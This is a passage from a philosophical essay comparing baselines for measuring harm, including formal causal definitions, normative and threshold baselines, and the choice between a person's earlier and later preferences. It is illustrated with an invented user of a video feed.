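| Board 1 | $1,000 | $1,200 | Harm of $200 |
| Board 2 | $100 | $0 | Benefit of $100 |

On the counterfactual account, hitting board 1 would harm you and hitting board 2 would benefit you, but you have no reason to prefer board 2. Carlson concludes that the account can't explain why we have reason to avoid harms and seek benefits.

The two rows use different baselines, so we can't use their last column to rank the options. If we compare both throws with not throwing, board 1 is a benefit of $1,000 and board 2 a benefit of $100, which is the right order. We can make the same mistake with real products. An app that looks harmful compared with an excellent alternative may still leave people better off than one that looks helpful compared with a terrible alternative.

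### Two formal definitions

In 2022, two groups of researchers published mathematical definitions of harm. Both definitions use causal models, which are sets of equations for how some variables determine others. With such a model, one can change a variable and work out what would follow. The researchers were partly concerned with automated systems, which have no informal sense of harm.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare an action with a default action that the researcher chooses, such as giving a placebo. Let a be the actual action, ā the default action, x the background circumstances, y the actual outcome and y* an outcome that the default might have produced. U is the person's utility, a number for how good an outcome is by her own preferences. For a discrete set of outcomes, the harm is

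h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)},

where the sum runs over every y*, and P is the probability that the default would have led to y*, given what actually happened. The "max" replaces negative differences with zero, so a chance that the default would have been worse doesn't cancel a chance that it would have been better. A matching formula for benefit reverses the subtraction.

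Their main example shows why they distinguish the two. Half of patients with a certain disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments therefore have an 80% survival rate. But everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died anyway, whereas half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have recovered without it. If survival counts as 1, death counts as 0, and the default is no treatment, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for treatment 2.

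Expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in average outcome, which here is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for both treatments. Treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. A trial that reported only survival rates couldn't distinguish them. Nobody can directly observe the 0.1 in a trial, because the same patient can't be both treated and untreated. Richens and colleagues calculate it from a causal model, and they say one can still put an upper bound on the harm without the full model.

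Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility, d, instead of a default action. It is a level of utility with which they compare the actual outcome, and it can vary with the context. Suppose an action x leads to outcome o. It harms the person if there is an alternative action x′ for which all three of these conditions hold:

1. u(o) < d, so the outcome is worse than the default.
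2. Doing x rather than x′ causes o rather than some better outcome o′.
3. u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is what would actually have followed from x′.

"Causes" has a technical meaning here. To test whether x caused o, we switch x to x′ and see whether the outcome changes, but we may hold some other variables at their actual values. In one example, a military drone bombs a refugee camp and kills everyone in it. Rebels were about to attack the camp and would have killed them all anyway. But the rebels did not actually kill them, and we can hold that fixed. If we then remove the bomb, the refugees live, so the bombing caused their deaths and counts as a harm.

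The third condition keeps this test from counting too many events as harms. In Near Accident, if we remove the push but hold fixed that the car didn't hit you, your knee is fine, so the push caused you to be hurt rather than unhurt. But without the push, the car would actually have hit you, which is worse than a skinned knee. The third condition therefore isn't met, and the push isn't a harm.

Phil's case is small enough to work through on both definitions. His utilities are the same as before: 10 if Knight leaves him alone, 4 if Knight chokes him and 0 if Knight dismembers him.

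| Default | Harm according to Richens and colleagues | Verdict according to Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Knight leaves Phil alone (d = 10) | max{0, 10 − 4} = 6 | Harm: 4 is below 10, and leaving him alone would have given 10 |
| Knight dismembers Phil (d = 0) | max{0, 0 − 4} = 0 | No harm: 4 is not below 0 |

The definitions agree here, but they can disagree when someone performs the default action. Suppose a doctor prescribes the standard drug, and the patient has a rare and severe allergic reaction. If prescribing that drug is the default action, Richens and colleagues' formula compares the prescription with itself, so it always gives zero harm. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, the prescription can still be a harm, because the patient would have been better off without it. Richens and colleagues could get the same answer by making "no drug" the default, but then they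 would be judging the doctor against a different standard.

The definition of Beckers and colleagues also gives an awkward result when one killer preempts another. If the first causes exactly as much suffering as the second would have, the third condition holds and there is a harm, but if he causes slightly less, it fails and there is none. Immerman finds it very strange that so small a difference could separate a great harm from no harm, and takes this as a reason to deny that there was harm in either case.

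Beckers and colleagues have extended their yes-or-no definition into a quantitative one that uses probabilities, so the two approaches now differ less in what they can measure. The extended definition still requires a choice of default, which they see as an advantage because it shows where many real disputes lie. Suppose a hospital's software misses an operable tumour that a human doctor would probably have found, and the patient dies. The family and the hospital may agree about every medical fact but disagree about the default. The family compares his death with what a human doctor would have achieved. The hospital might reply that the software makes fewer mistakes overall, and that the only fair comparison is with other outcomes its policy could have produced.

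### How long to keep comparing

Even when the alternative is fixed, the result depends on the period we measure. Suppose a pill makes someone 1 point better off than she would otherwise have been for six months, then 1 point worse off for the next eighteen. We can measure the total effect in point-months, where one point-month is a difference of one point lasting one month.

| End of month | Difference in that month | Total so far, in point-months |
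|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1 | +3 |
| 6 | +1 | +6 |
| 12 | −1 | 0 |
| 24 | −1 | −12 |

A six-month study would find a gain of 6 point-months and a two-year study would find a loss of 12, and both would be correct. By twelve months, people's gains and losses would exactly cancel out, but a researcher who asked only how they were doing that month would find them 1 point worse off than a comparison group.

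Matthew Hanser used a similar case to object to counterfactual accounts. In the television series *The Six Million Dollar Man*, an accident shatters a man's legs, and he then gets bionic legs that are better than the originals. He is better off in the long run, but Hanser thinks the accident harmed him at first. Northcott replies that we can ask whether the accident harmed him in the short run or in the long run. Likewise, an economic policy can raise output this year and lower it next year, and whether we call it harmful depends on which year we care about.

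Northcott is right that there is no contradiction here. But someone who chooses the period after seeing the results can often choose whether the person counts as harmed, so researchers should fix the period in advance and report it with the result. They also need to estimate how the person would otherwise have been doing throughout the period, because a single estimate for the final month can't show that the person was better off than they would have been at some times and worse off at others.

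The same comparison can measure harm over a whole life. Carlson suggests reading "better off on balance" as having more total lifetime wellbeing, and the account uses this reading to explain the harm of death. If a woman dies at fifty and would otherwise have had thirty more good years, her life contains less wellbeing than it would have. We only have to compare the two totals, not say how well off she is after her death.

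Adding up months in this way assumes that each counts equally. Someone who thinks an improving life is better than a declining one would object to the pill even if its good and bad months cancelled out. A terrible year may also barely change the whole-life total. A person can suffer serious harm during a year without being harmed over her life, and a report that gives only the result for the year or only the result for her life leaves out something she would want to know.

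### Mira's gain of one point

In the invented figures, Mira ended the year at 6 and would have ended it at 5 without the feed. The harm is 5 − 6 = −1, so she gained 1 point relative to the counterfactual baseline, even though she finished 1 point below where she started. Her friend moved away in both versions of the year, so the move no longer distorts the comparison.

The 5 depends on what Mira would have done instead. Suppose it describes a year on a rival company's feed, and that with no feed she would have joined a choir and ended the year at 7. The company could then truthfully say that she would have been worse off with its rival's feed, even though she would have been better off with neither. Feit's idea of plural harm is useful here because the two feeds could together leave her worse off even if removing either one alone would not help her.

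The figures also measure her satisfaction only at the end of the year. If the feed had made her miserable for ten months and happier for the last two, the final scores could still be 6 and 5, even though her total satisfaction over the year was lower than it would have been without the feed.

Even with a better estimate of the 5, subtracting it from the 6 could be misleading, because a year with the feed has changed what Mira wants. She may be judging her life by different standards from those she would have used without it. Scoring both versions of the year by her earlier preferences gives 3 with the feed and 5 without it, a loss of 2. Scoring them by her later preferences gives 6 and 4, a gain of 2. The formal definitions don't settle which preferences to use, because both start from a utility function that someone has already chosen.

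## Comparing people with what they were owed or with a minimum level

On a normative baseline, someone harms you if and only if they leave you worse off than you would have been if they had met their obligations. We naturally make this kind of comparison when an owner neglects a dog. We compare the dog with one whose owner looks after it properly, and we don't need to know how the dog was doing last month or what its owner would otherwise have done to it.

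### The moral minimum

Immerman develops a version of this rule, which he calls the moral minimum account, but ultimately rejects it. You do the moral minimum if you meet your obligations without going beyond them. Choking Phil violates an obligation, and buying him a cruise goes beyond what Knight owes him. Knight could have done the moral minimum by nodding calmly at Phil or ignoring him, and either would have left Phil at 10. The choking therefore does 6 points of harm, as it does on the do-nothing baseline.

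The moral minimum account works best in cases of neglect. Suppose the dog's owner is so cruel that he would have abused the dog if he hadn't neglected it. On the ordinary counterfactual account, the neglect benefits the dog. On the do-nothing baseline, it is only a failure to benefit. On the moral minimum account, it is a harm, because the dog would have been better off if its owner had looked after it as he should. The account also plausibly implies that the very bad school harmed the girl who spent three years there, because it owed her decent teaching. This holds even though she reads better than she did at six, and even if the only other school nearby was worse.

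A tree branch has no obligations, so the account can't explain how a falling branch harms someone. Immerman isn't sure that this is a serious problem, since ethics is mostly about actions. It is more of a problem for measurement, because Mira's friend presumably had no obligation to stay. With a normative baseline, we would count no loss from the friend's move, even if it was the worst thing that happened to Mira all year.

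### Dog Attack

Immerman's main objection is a case he calls Dog Attack. A parent is walking with a toddler when an angry dog runs out of a house to attack the child. The only way to stop the dog is to throw a rock. The parent throws one and injures the dog's shoulder, and the dog yelps and runs away.

The parent was obliged to throw the rock, so throwing it was the moral minimum. The dog is therefore as well off as if the parent had done the moral minimum, and on this account the rock didn't harm it, which is clearly wrong. Immerman also describes the reverse situation, in which you promise your spouse to do something nice for your in-laws and do slightly less than you promised. You leave them worse off than if you had met your obligation, but you still help them. He concludes that a good baseline should treat harm and obligation as independent.

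A defender could reply that in both cases the duty was to someone else, the toddler in the parent's case and your spouse in yours. If we count only what the parent owed the dog, and the parent owed it some care not to injure it, then the rock counts as a harm. This reply improves the account, but it doesn't help with punishment. Suppose a court gives a criminal exactly the sentence he deserves, a year in prison. Nobody owed him his freedom, so the sentence leaves him no worse off than if everyone had treated him as they should. *Harm and Its Moral Significance* (Shiffrin 2012) raises this problem for a baseline of what people deserve, which would make deserved harm impossible. Yet even people who think a punishment is deserved usually want some further reason for inflicting it, which suggests that they still see it as a harm.

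Ordinary speech supports Immerman here. If a police officer accused of harming someone answers "I was just doing what I was supposed to", the answer sounds like an excuse for the harm, whereas "I didn't do anything to him" would be a denial. Immerman takes this to favour his do-nothing account, though *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* argues that the account fails when an agent does several things at once.

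### When obligations depend on harm

Many moral theories include a duty not to harm others. If we also define harm in terms of duties, the definitions become circular. Suppose Knight's only duty to Phil is not to harm him, and harming Phil means leaving him worse off than if Knight had done his duty. We could then say that the choking violates Knight's duty, that he should have left Phil at 10, and that the choking harms Phil because 4 is less than 10. But we could equally say that the choking violates no duty. Then Knight has done his duty, so Phil is no worse off than he would be if Knight had done it, and the choking is harmless. Both answers are consistent with the definitions, so we can't use the definitions to decide which is right.

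Immerman doesn't think the circularity is necessarily a serious problem, because people want an account of harm for different purposes. Sometimes the duty has another source. If a landlord promised to heat a flat to 19 degrees, the promise creates the duty, and we can work out what the cold did to the tenant without first deciding what counts as harm. But the circularity is a serious problem when someone is using harm to find out what the duties are. For example, John Stuart Mill's harm principle allows the state to restrict people's liberty only to prevent harm to others, so a legislator who applies it can't define harm by what the law already requires. Likewise, a regulator whose only rule is that a feed must not harm its users can't use "the feed that follows the rule" as the baseline for harm.

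The philosopher Ben Bradley proposed several tests for theories of harm, including that a theory shouldn't presuppose that harming is wrong. Rabenberg accepts this test. The moral minimum account fails it, because it implies that nobody who does exactly what they ought to do can harm anyone.

### An acceptable level for a child

What people owe children is an awkward baseline, because a child's life can go badly even when everyone around them does what they should. Suppose the girl's teachers met all their obligations but had sixty pupils and hardly any books. At nine she reads like a typical seven-year-old, but she has lost nothing compared with what her teachers owed her.

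An interest-based baseline handles this by comparing how well a child's interests are fulfilled with an acceptable level, whether or not anyone has a duty to provide that level. If an acceptable level for a nine-year-old is to read roughly as well as other nine-year-olds, the girl is below it, whoever is to blame. The acceptable level can also change with age.

The interest-based baseline requires someone to decide what is acceptable, which is difficult because people disagree about how children should live. The right baseline may also depend on what the finding is for. A court deciding whether to take a child from her parents has good reason to ask what they owed her and how she would fare elsewhere, while a school planning extra lessons only needs to know who is behind. It therefore makes more sense to use the interest-based baseline alongside the others than in place of them.

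### States that are bad whatever the alternative

An acceptable level is a kind of threshold. Some philosophers go further and hold a non-comparative account, on which certain states are harms whatever we compare them with.

Part of the motivation comes from cases where an action determines who will exist. *Harming as Causing Harm* (Harman 2009) describes a woman with a temporary condition. If she conceives now, her child will be blind, but if she waits three months, she can have a child who will not be. Conceiving now seems wrong because of what it does to the child. But it doesn't make him worse off than he was before, because he didn't exist, or worse off than he would otherwise have been, because he would never have existed and his life is worth living. A normative baseline doesn't help, because if the mother had met her obligation to wait, she would have had a different child.

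Harman holds that you harm someone if you cause them pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death. In Harman (2004), *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, the point of comparison is a healthy bodily state, meaning the normal state for a member of the species, with a normal lifespan. This baseline is fixed and doesn't depend on the person's past or prospects. Her view also deals with Phil's case, since choking hurts whatever Knight would have done instead.

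On Harman's account, a surgeon who removes a swollen appendix harms the patient by cutting him open. She accepts this, but thinks the surgery is permissible because it prevents a greater harm, and that seeing it as a harm explains why surgery is a last resort. She doesn't think a benefit can justify a harm merely by being larger. Shiffrin agrees that harms and benefits aren't symmetrical. She argues that patients who receive a benefit through a harm they didn't consent to could fairly demand compensation, even if they are glad of the benefit, but not if the doctor harmed them to save them from something worse. If Harman and Shiffrin are right, adding someone's gains and losses into one score leaves out the morally important difference between preventing harm and providing a benefit.

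Gardner (2014) argues that the non-comparative account is inadequate, but that harm could still explain what is wrong with actions like the woman's. She lists Bradley among the account's other critics. Another of Bradley's tests is that a theory should explain what all harms have in common, which a list of bad states doesn't do. Shiffrin similarly complains that Harman's view doesn't explain why harms should be limited to defects of health.

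### Harm as a clash with the will

On Shiffrin's view, all harms are conditions that either clash substantially with what a person wills or are so foreign to her that they are severely cut off from her will. Pain compels her attention, and death ends her ability to carry out her will. A person can have many unfulfilled wishes without her life becoming foreign to her. But if nearly all her wishes go unfulfilled, she may come to endure her life as if she were watching it from inside.

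Rabenberg thinks Shiffrin's account excludes too much. He doubts that mice have wills, but is sure that they can suffer harm. He also thinks a broken arm would harm a man so depressed that he wants nothing. Shiffrin treats damage to plants and insects as harm only in an extended sense. Rabenberg replies that people usually consider death the worst harm, and that death isn't exclusive to persons. His remaining objection is that a parent who calls a child in from the mud thwarts her will without harming her. This objection is weaker, because Shiffrin requires a *substantial* clash with the will.

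The more serious problem for measurement is that a person's will can change. Suppose the feed made Mira despise a job she used to like. On Shiffrin's view, the job could become a harm to her even though nothing about it had changed. Now suppose the feed fills her evenings with videos she would once have considered a waste of her life, but also makes her want evenings like that. Her evenings no longer clash with her will, so on this view they apparently no longer harm her.

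Rabenberg tests the view with a case in which a brain injury reduces a genius to average intelligence and also gives her the desires of an average person, so her new condition doesn't conflict with her will. He thinks she has still suffered harm, and not just because a brain injury is a bodily injury. This seems right, since otherwise an injury could become less harmful by taking away the victim's ability to care about it.

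Shiffrin's partial answer is that a persistent preference may itself be a harm if the person disowns it and can't get rid of it. If Mira wishes she didn't want the feed, wanting it may harm her even on evenings when she gets to watch. But this doesn't cover a change so complete that she is content with her new wants. If we call that change a harm because she would have rejected those wants a year ago, we need a reason to judge her present life by a will she no longer has.

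### Where to put the threshold

An account of harm could leave out the person's will and set a minimum level of wellbeing. Shiffrin rejects a single overall minimum, because a billionaire who breaks his leg could stay well above it and still be harmed. Separate minimums for health, money and so on would fix this, but she points out that deciding where to set them reopens the question of what harm is.

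Rabenberg considers a flexible version, in which the minimums vary with a person's projects and stage of life. It still misses losses to people who remain well off, such as the genius reduced to average intelligence and the billionaire who loses a thousand dollars. Shiffrin denies that the billionaire's loss is a harm, partly because she finds it troubling to count every redistribution of undeserved wealth as harmful. Rabenberg thinks the billionaire would plainly be harmed if someone stole the money, and that the theft would add a wrong without changing the loss. He accepts that egalitarian policies cause harms, though these may be justified.

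Harman can accept these cases, since she claims only that causing a bad state is sufficient for harm, not that it is necessary. Improvements that leave someone badly off are harder for her. If a doctor takes a patient from 10 units below the minimum to 5 below, Harman says that the doctor hasn't caused a bad state, only prevented a worse one. Rabenberg replies that the wizard in his magic-wand case does cause you to have a bad arm. Harman could call this a permissible harm, like surgery, but unlike a surgeon, who cuts something that was intact, the wizard damages nothing.

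Unruh's hybrid account includes the losses that a threshold misses by also counting people who are worse off than before. Anyone who uses a threshold alone still has to decide how to summarise the results. In the invented figures below, three people use a product and the minimum is 5.5. The shortfall is how far someone is below the minimum, or max{0, 5.5 − wellbeing}.

| Person | Before | After | Shortfall before | Shortfall after |
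|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 5.6 | 5.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Cleo | 3 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The number of people below the minimum rises from one to two, while the total shortfall drops from 2.5 to 0.6. Ada loses the most, but her loss changes neither figure. A researcher who reported only the number of people below the minimum would make the product look harmful, mostly because Ben, who was already close to the minimum, fell below it.

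### Comparing someone with people in general

A researcher could avoid choosing a minimum by comparing each person with people in general, for example with the median person. But then close to half the population would count as being in a harmed state, however well everyone was doing. Comparing people with the median also makes widespread harms hard to detect. If a product lowered everyone's wellbeing by one point, the median would also fall by one point, and the number of people below it would not change. Using the median from before the product existed would avoid this problem, but that is a historical baseline for a whole population.

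Harman's healthy state doesn't change in this way, because it is the state of an organism without damage or disease, however common those are. Shiffrin goes further and counts even ordinary pains and natural deaths as harms, because our reasons to prevent them are no weaker when they happen to everyone. She also thinks a condition's harm depends on the person's surroundings. On Martha's Vineyard in the nineteenth century, both hearing and deaf people used sign language, so being deaf there might have been a much smaller harm than elsewhere, or no harm at all. A comparison with the normal state of the species would miss that difference.

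"Normal" can also mean how things should be. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon suggested to Rabenberg that a person might suffer harm when she is worse off in some respect than would be normal for her in this sense. This avoids the problems with medians but brings back the question of what people ought to have.

### Mira's loss of half a point

Mira ended the year at 6, but would have ended it at 6.5 with the feed the company owed her, so the harm is 6.5 − 6 = 0.5. This is consistent with her gain of 1 point over having no feed, because the company can improve her year and still do less for her than it should.

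The 6.5 baseline needs justification, because nobody owed Mira a video feed. The company might have met its obligations by offering her nothing, in which case she would have ended the year at 5, one point lower than she did. Counting a loss of 0.5 therefore assumes a conditional duty, that a company offering a feed must design it in a certain way. Similarly, a doctor may be free to turn a patient away but owes her proper care once treatment starts. To defend the 6.5, a researcher would have to say what the duty requires and then estimate how Mira would have fared if the company had followed it.

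Mira's rating of 6 is above the threshold baseline's minimum of 5.5, so she is not in a harmed state, and her fall from 7 doesn't count. Without the feed she would have been at 5, below the minimum. But if the minimum were 6.5, she would be in a harmed state with the feed she used. Her overall rating could also hide a shortfall in one part of her life, such as friendship.

None of this applies Shiffrin's test, because a satisfaction rating doesn't show whether Mira's life goes against her will. Her preferences are closer to what Shiffrin has in mind, but her earlier and later preferences about the year conflict.

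## Choosing between a person's earlier and later preferences

Choosing the counterfactual baseline doesn't settle whether the feed harmed Mira, because the answer also depends on whether we use her earlier or later preferences. She is 2 points worse off with the feed by her earlier preferences (3 with it, 5 without) and 2 points better off by her later ones (6 with it, 4 without).

To put this generally, let U_P(life) be the score of a life by a set of preferences P. The effect of an event on a person is then

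effect = U_P(actual life) − U_P(baseline life),

and a negative effect is a harm. The two verdicts on Mira come from using her earlier preferences (E) or her later ones (L) as P. Designers of recommender systems face the same choice when they decide what an algorithm should maximise.

A third calculation scores each life by the preferences she would hold while living it. With the feed, she has her later preferences, and her life scores 6 by them. We assume that without the feed she would have kept her earlier preferences, and that life scores 5 by them. The gain is therefore U_L(actual life) − U_E(baseline life) = 6 − 5 = 1 point.

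This mixed comparison requires the extra assumption that Mira's earlier and later scores share a scale, because the zero point and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, like those of Celsius and Fahrenheit. If we lower all her later scores by 2, they describe the same preferences and still favour the feed by 2 points (4 against 2), but the mixed comparison becomes 4 − 5 = −1, a loss instead of a gain. One way to build a shared scale is to find things Mira cares about as much as she did before, such as avoiding toothache, and give them the same scores on both scales. But this only works if she does care about them equally, and we can't know that without already comparing her attitudes across the change.

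The calculation also assumes that her preferences would have stayed the same without the feed, but they might have changed anyway. For example, losing a close friend could have made her value company more. Strictly, the induced preference shift is the difference between what she wants now and what she would want now without the feed. A survey from before the year can only approximate what she would want now without the feed.

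### What she wanted before

The main reason to use the earlier preferences is that the feed had no chance to influence them. Using them also fits a common view of rational choice. The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs holds that people should choose by their current utilities, even when they know that their future selves will disagree. But this is advice for someone facing a decision. At the end of the year, Mira's current preferences are her later ones, so by the same advice she would use those to decide whether to keep the app.

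Using only earlier preferences also makes personal growth look like harm. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) imagines deciding whether to adopt a child. He has a close group of friends and helps run an evening club for cognitively disabled adults, and he prefers this life to being a parent. But he knows that if he adopted, he would come to love the child and prefer being a parent. Adopting would harm him by the standard of his earlier preferences, even if he were glad of it for the next thirty years.

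Derek Parfit raised the problem by describing how he wanted above all to become a poet when he was young, and later stopped wanting to. It sounds odd to say that he was worse off for not being one. *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires* (Asker, 2024) discusses several ways of avoiding this result. The simplest is to note that many desires are conditional on their own persistence. In one example, Chris has wanted for years to hear rock music on his fiftieth birthday, but a week beforehand his tastes start to change, and on the day he wants easy listening. If he wanted rock only on condition that he would still want it on the day, the change of taste cancels the desire, and playing easy listening doesn't frustrate it.

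Leaving out preferences that people want satisfied only if they still hold them doesn't help with Parfit, who wanted to be a poet whether or not he would still want it when he grew up. Ideals are often like this. Someone who wants to be a Buddhist in old age usually wants it even if they later stop caring about it. A researcher could apply this distinction by asking people at the start of a study which preferences they would want others to respect even if they lost them, then leaving the rest out of the earlier score.

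David Boonin, whose view Asker criticises, accepts that frustrating an unconditional desire harms a person even if she has since given it up. He makes this more plausible by distinguishing harm to a person's life as a whole from harm to the rest of her life. If Chris's desire for rock was unconditional, easy listening makes his life as a whole go worse in one respect but improves his life from the birthday onwards.

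Asker gives the counterexample of Andy, who wants exactly one poem recited on his eightieth birthday. He first chooses Maya Angelou's *Still I Rise*, then thinks it over and chooses her *On Aging* instead. A few days before the party, a stroke leaves him unable to have desires about anything as complex as poetry. His family recites *On Aging*. Since Andy no longer has any desires about poems, the recital affects only his whole-life score, by frustrating his first desire and satisfying his second. If the two desires count equally, they cancel out, and the family has no reason to prefer either poem for his sake. But it seems clear that they should recite the one he last wanted.

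Asker therefore defends a modified principle, which says that an event harms someone if she wants something, the event prevents it, and she won't abandon the desire before the time when she would have got it. Changing one's mind counts as abandoning a desire, even if it happens subconsciously, but losing the desire to a stroke or death doesn't. So Andy's wish for *On Aging* still counts, but his wish for *Still I Rise* doesn't.

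Douglas Portmore objects that this can be arbitrary. If Andy had kept switching between the poems, the one that counted would depend on when he had the stroke. A person might also work towards a goal for many years and drop it because of a sudden infatuation, and it seems implausible that frustrating that goal would then do no harm at all. Asker replies that her principle gives only a sufficient condition for harm, so it doesn't rule out harm in other cases. She adds that one could restrict the principle to stable, long-standing desires.

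The reply is enough for her aim of showing that events after a person's death can harm them, but not for Mira's case. Suppose the feed first made Mira stop wanting evenings with friends, and then took up those evenings. She had abandoned the desire by the time it would have been frustrated, so the principle doesn't identify any harm. A product could avoid counting as harmful under this principle by changing what people want before depriving them of it. Asker mentions that desires formed artificially or through some other suspect process may not count towards wellbeing. To cover Mira's case, we would also need to decide how to treat desires that someone *loses* through such a process.

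### What she wants afterwards

Later preferences are informed by experience. Before the year, Mira could only guess what living with the feed would be like. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that nobody can fully know in advance what becoming a parent is like, and that it also changes a person's core preferences. She calls such experiences transformative. If Paul is right, the earlier Mira may not be a reliable judge of the life she was about to lead.

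But a company that can change what people want can also change how they judge the company. In a variation on Pettigrew's adoption case, he is strongly opposed to adopting, and his government pushes him into it with subliminal messages and emotional blackmail. By the time he learns how it was done, months later, he loves the child so much that he is glad the government did it. The government's intervention passes the "as judged by themselves" test that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed for nudges, which are ways of steering people's choices without removing any options. Pettigrew still thinks the government's methods are incompatible with autonomy. This seems right, though he could have lost some autonomy and still be better off.

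Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, questions the step from "I'll be glad I did it" to "I should do it". In her example, a woman conceives now instead of waiting three months. The woman will love her child and be glad that she didn't wait. Her gladness is reasonable, because it comes from her attachment to this particular child. But if she had waited, she would have loved a different child and been glad of that. So she can't use her future gladness to decide whether to wait. Similarly, Mira's preference for life with the feed might only show that she has become attached to the life she has. If she had joined a choir, she might now be just as glad about the choir.

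A preference is satisfied when the world matches it, so we can satisfy people by changing the world or by changing what they want. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke describes an extreme case of the second method, a preference adjustment machine that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and gives her very strong preferences for whatever is already true. If the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, she will passionately want it to have died on a Tuesday. Judged by their later preferences, everyone who uses the machine benefits greatly, however badly their lives are going.

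Zinke accepts that we may sometimes satisfy people by changing what they want. If a teenager with a terrible voice longs to be a pop star, her parents would do well to interest her in painting or sport. When one member of a couple wants to honeymoon by the sea and the other in the mountains, the best solution may be for one to change their mind. Zinke considers a rule that we should satisfy people's existing preferences and change them only if that is impossible. The rule gives sensible answers, but she doubts that a theory based only on preference satisfaction can justify it. The reason for giving priority to existing preferences seems to be that people should shape their own preferences, which is a different value from satisfying them.

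Richard Arneson gives an example closer to real life. He imagines being married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and dedicated to philosophy and mountain biking. He could take a pill that would replace all these desires with desires for only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. Judged by his later preferences, he should take it. Adding up satisfaction over his lifetime gives the same answer, since we can stipulate that the gains exceed the losses to his old desires. John Rawls objected to this way of thinking because it requires people to be ready "even to abandon attachments and loyalties" for the sake of more satisfaction.

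We could avoid this by saying that it is good for a person to have her preferences satisfied, but that she gains nothing from acquiring a new preference and having that satisfied too. Philosophers have developed views of this kind, which handle the pill, the machine and Parfit's addictive drug well. But they have trouble with education, because they imply that a child who learns to love music gains nothing from this love except where it serves something she already wanted. Alternatively, we could say that the lives before and after the pill in Arneson's example are too different to compare. But Arneson points out that if this were so, and a friend swallowed the pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sorry for his sake. This is hard to believe when the friend has just stopped caring about his family.

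"Later" is also ambiguous. In Pettigrew's example of temptation, at 1 p.m. he would like to look at social media for five minutes, but would rather not look at all than spend half an hour on it. Once he logs on, he will want to spend the half hour.

| Time | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:00, before logging on | 5 minutes | None | 30 minutes |
| 1:05, while logged on | 30 minutes | 5 minutes | None |
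| 1:31, after logging off | 5 minutes | None | 30 minutes |

He ranks staying on for half an hour first in a survey taken inside the app at 1:05, and last in one taken at 1:31. Pettigrew notes that people readily side with the earlier preferences in cases like this, where the change is brief and reverses itself, but not when someone becomes a parent. So if we use later preferences at all, we should measure them when the person is away from the product, and more than once.

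### Scoring each life from the inside

Bykvist's example of the person who will regret marrying if she marries, and regret staying single if she doesn't, is a problem for both of these approaches. If we tell her to go by the preferences she will have later, she can't follow the advice until she has decided what to do. In *Prudence for Changing Selves*, Bykvist concludes that what you ought to do for your own sake depends on how you would feel about a life while leading it, not on how you would feel about it if you never led it.

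Suppose a woman is deciding whether to marry. If she married, she would score marriage at 4 and single life at 6. If she stayed single, she would score marriage at 8 and single life at 5. Either way, she would think the other life was better. On Bykvist's approach, we count only her score for the life she would be leading, which is 4 if she marries and 5 if she stays single, so she should stay single.

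For Mira, the same approach ignores the 3 and the 4 and gives the gain of 1 point. It has the advantage of treating both lives alike, since the person living each life scores it. It also allows for personal growth, because a new parent's love for the child counts in favour of parenthood.

However, this comparison needs a shared scale more than the others do, and it doesn't solve the problem of manipulation. If Arneson's pill makes his life score highly from the inside, it counts as a benefit. Bykvist asks which life would be better for the person choosing, and accepting the pill isn't an absurd answer to that question. But someone assessing a product wants to know more than whether its users are contented. If a feed can raise its score by making people less demanding, a high score from the inside is weak evidence that it served them well.

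### Requiring agreement, or taking an average

We could avoid choosing between the two sets of preferences by counting something as a harm only if it is worse by both. Mira's two sets differ on the year as a whole, so we couldn't say whether it harmed her overall. But we might still find harm in parts of it. If she wanted good sleep before the year began and still wants it now, her lost sleep is a partial harm by either set. Researchers could use this approach to identify losses without relying on a disputed choice between the sets.

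Suppose something counts as harming a person only if it is worse by both their earlier and later preferences. A product that changed people so completely that they always approved of the result could then never count as harming them. Requiring both sets of preferences to agree before something counts as a benefit would create the opposite problem, because growth that went against a person's earlier preferences could never count as a benefit. The lack of a verdict when the two sets disagree therefore shouldn't be read as a finding that no harm occurred.

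Pettigrew prefers a weighted average of the person's utilities at different times. He treats a person as a series of selves, each with its own utilities, and thinks the self making a decision should take the others into account. In the adoption case, the score for adopting would be a weighted average of his current utility for it, those of his past selves, and those of the future selves who would exist if he adopted.

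The result depends on which selves we include for each option. We could score both of Mira's possible lives using both her earlier and her later preferences. But on Pettigrew's approach, the self who has used the feed for a year exists only in the life with the feed, so her preferences count only towards that life's score. We assume that Mira's preferences stay the same in the life without the feed, so that life scores 5 whatever the weights. The following table shows the effect of the feed under each way of averaging, leaving out her selves from before and during the year.

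| Weight on earlier preferences | Both sets score both lives | Each life scored by the selves in it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2 | +1 |
| 0.25 | +1 | +0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.75 | −1 | −1.25 |
| 1 | −2 | −2 |

With equal weights, the feed made no difference by the first method and harmed her slightly by the second. With other weights, either method can give a gain or a loss. Pettigrew leaves open how to set the weights, including whether the current self should get more than the others and whether past selves should get any. If past selves get some weight, the young Parfit's wish to be a poet still counts decades later, but it doesn't override everything he has wanted since.

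Averages also depend on the scales. If we lower all of Mira's later scores by 2, the first method's results don't change, because the 2 cancels out when we subtract one life's scores from the other's. But at a weight of 0.25, the second method's result drops from +0.25 to −1.25. Doubling the later scores instead would affect both methods. A person can reasonably use a weighted average to make up her own mind, since she has to choose somehow. In a study, a single number would hide the disagreement, and readers would learn more from seeing the −2 and the +2.

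### Preferences about how one's preferences change

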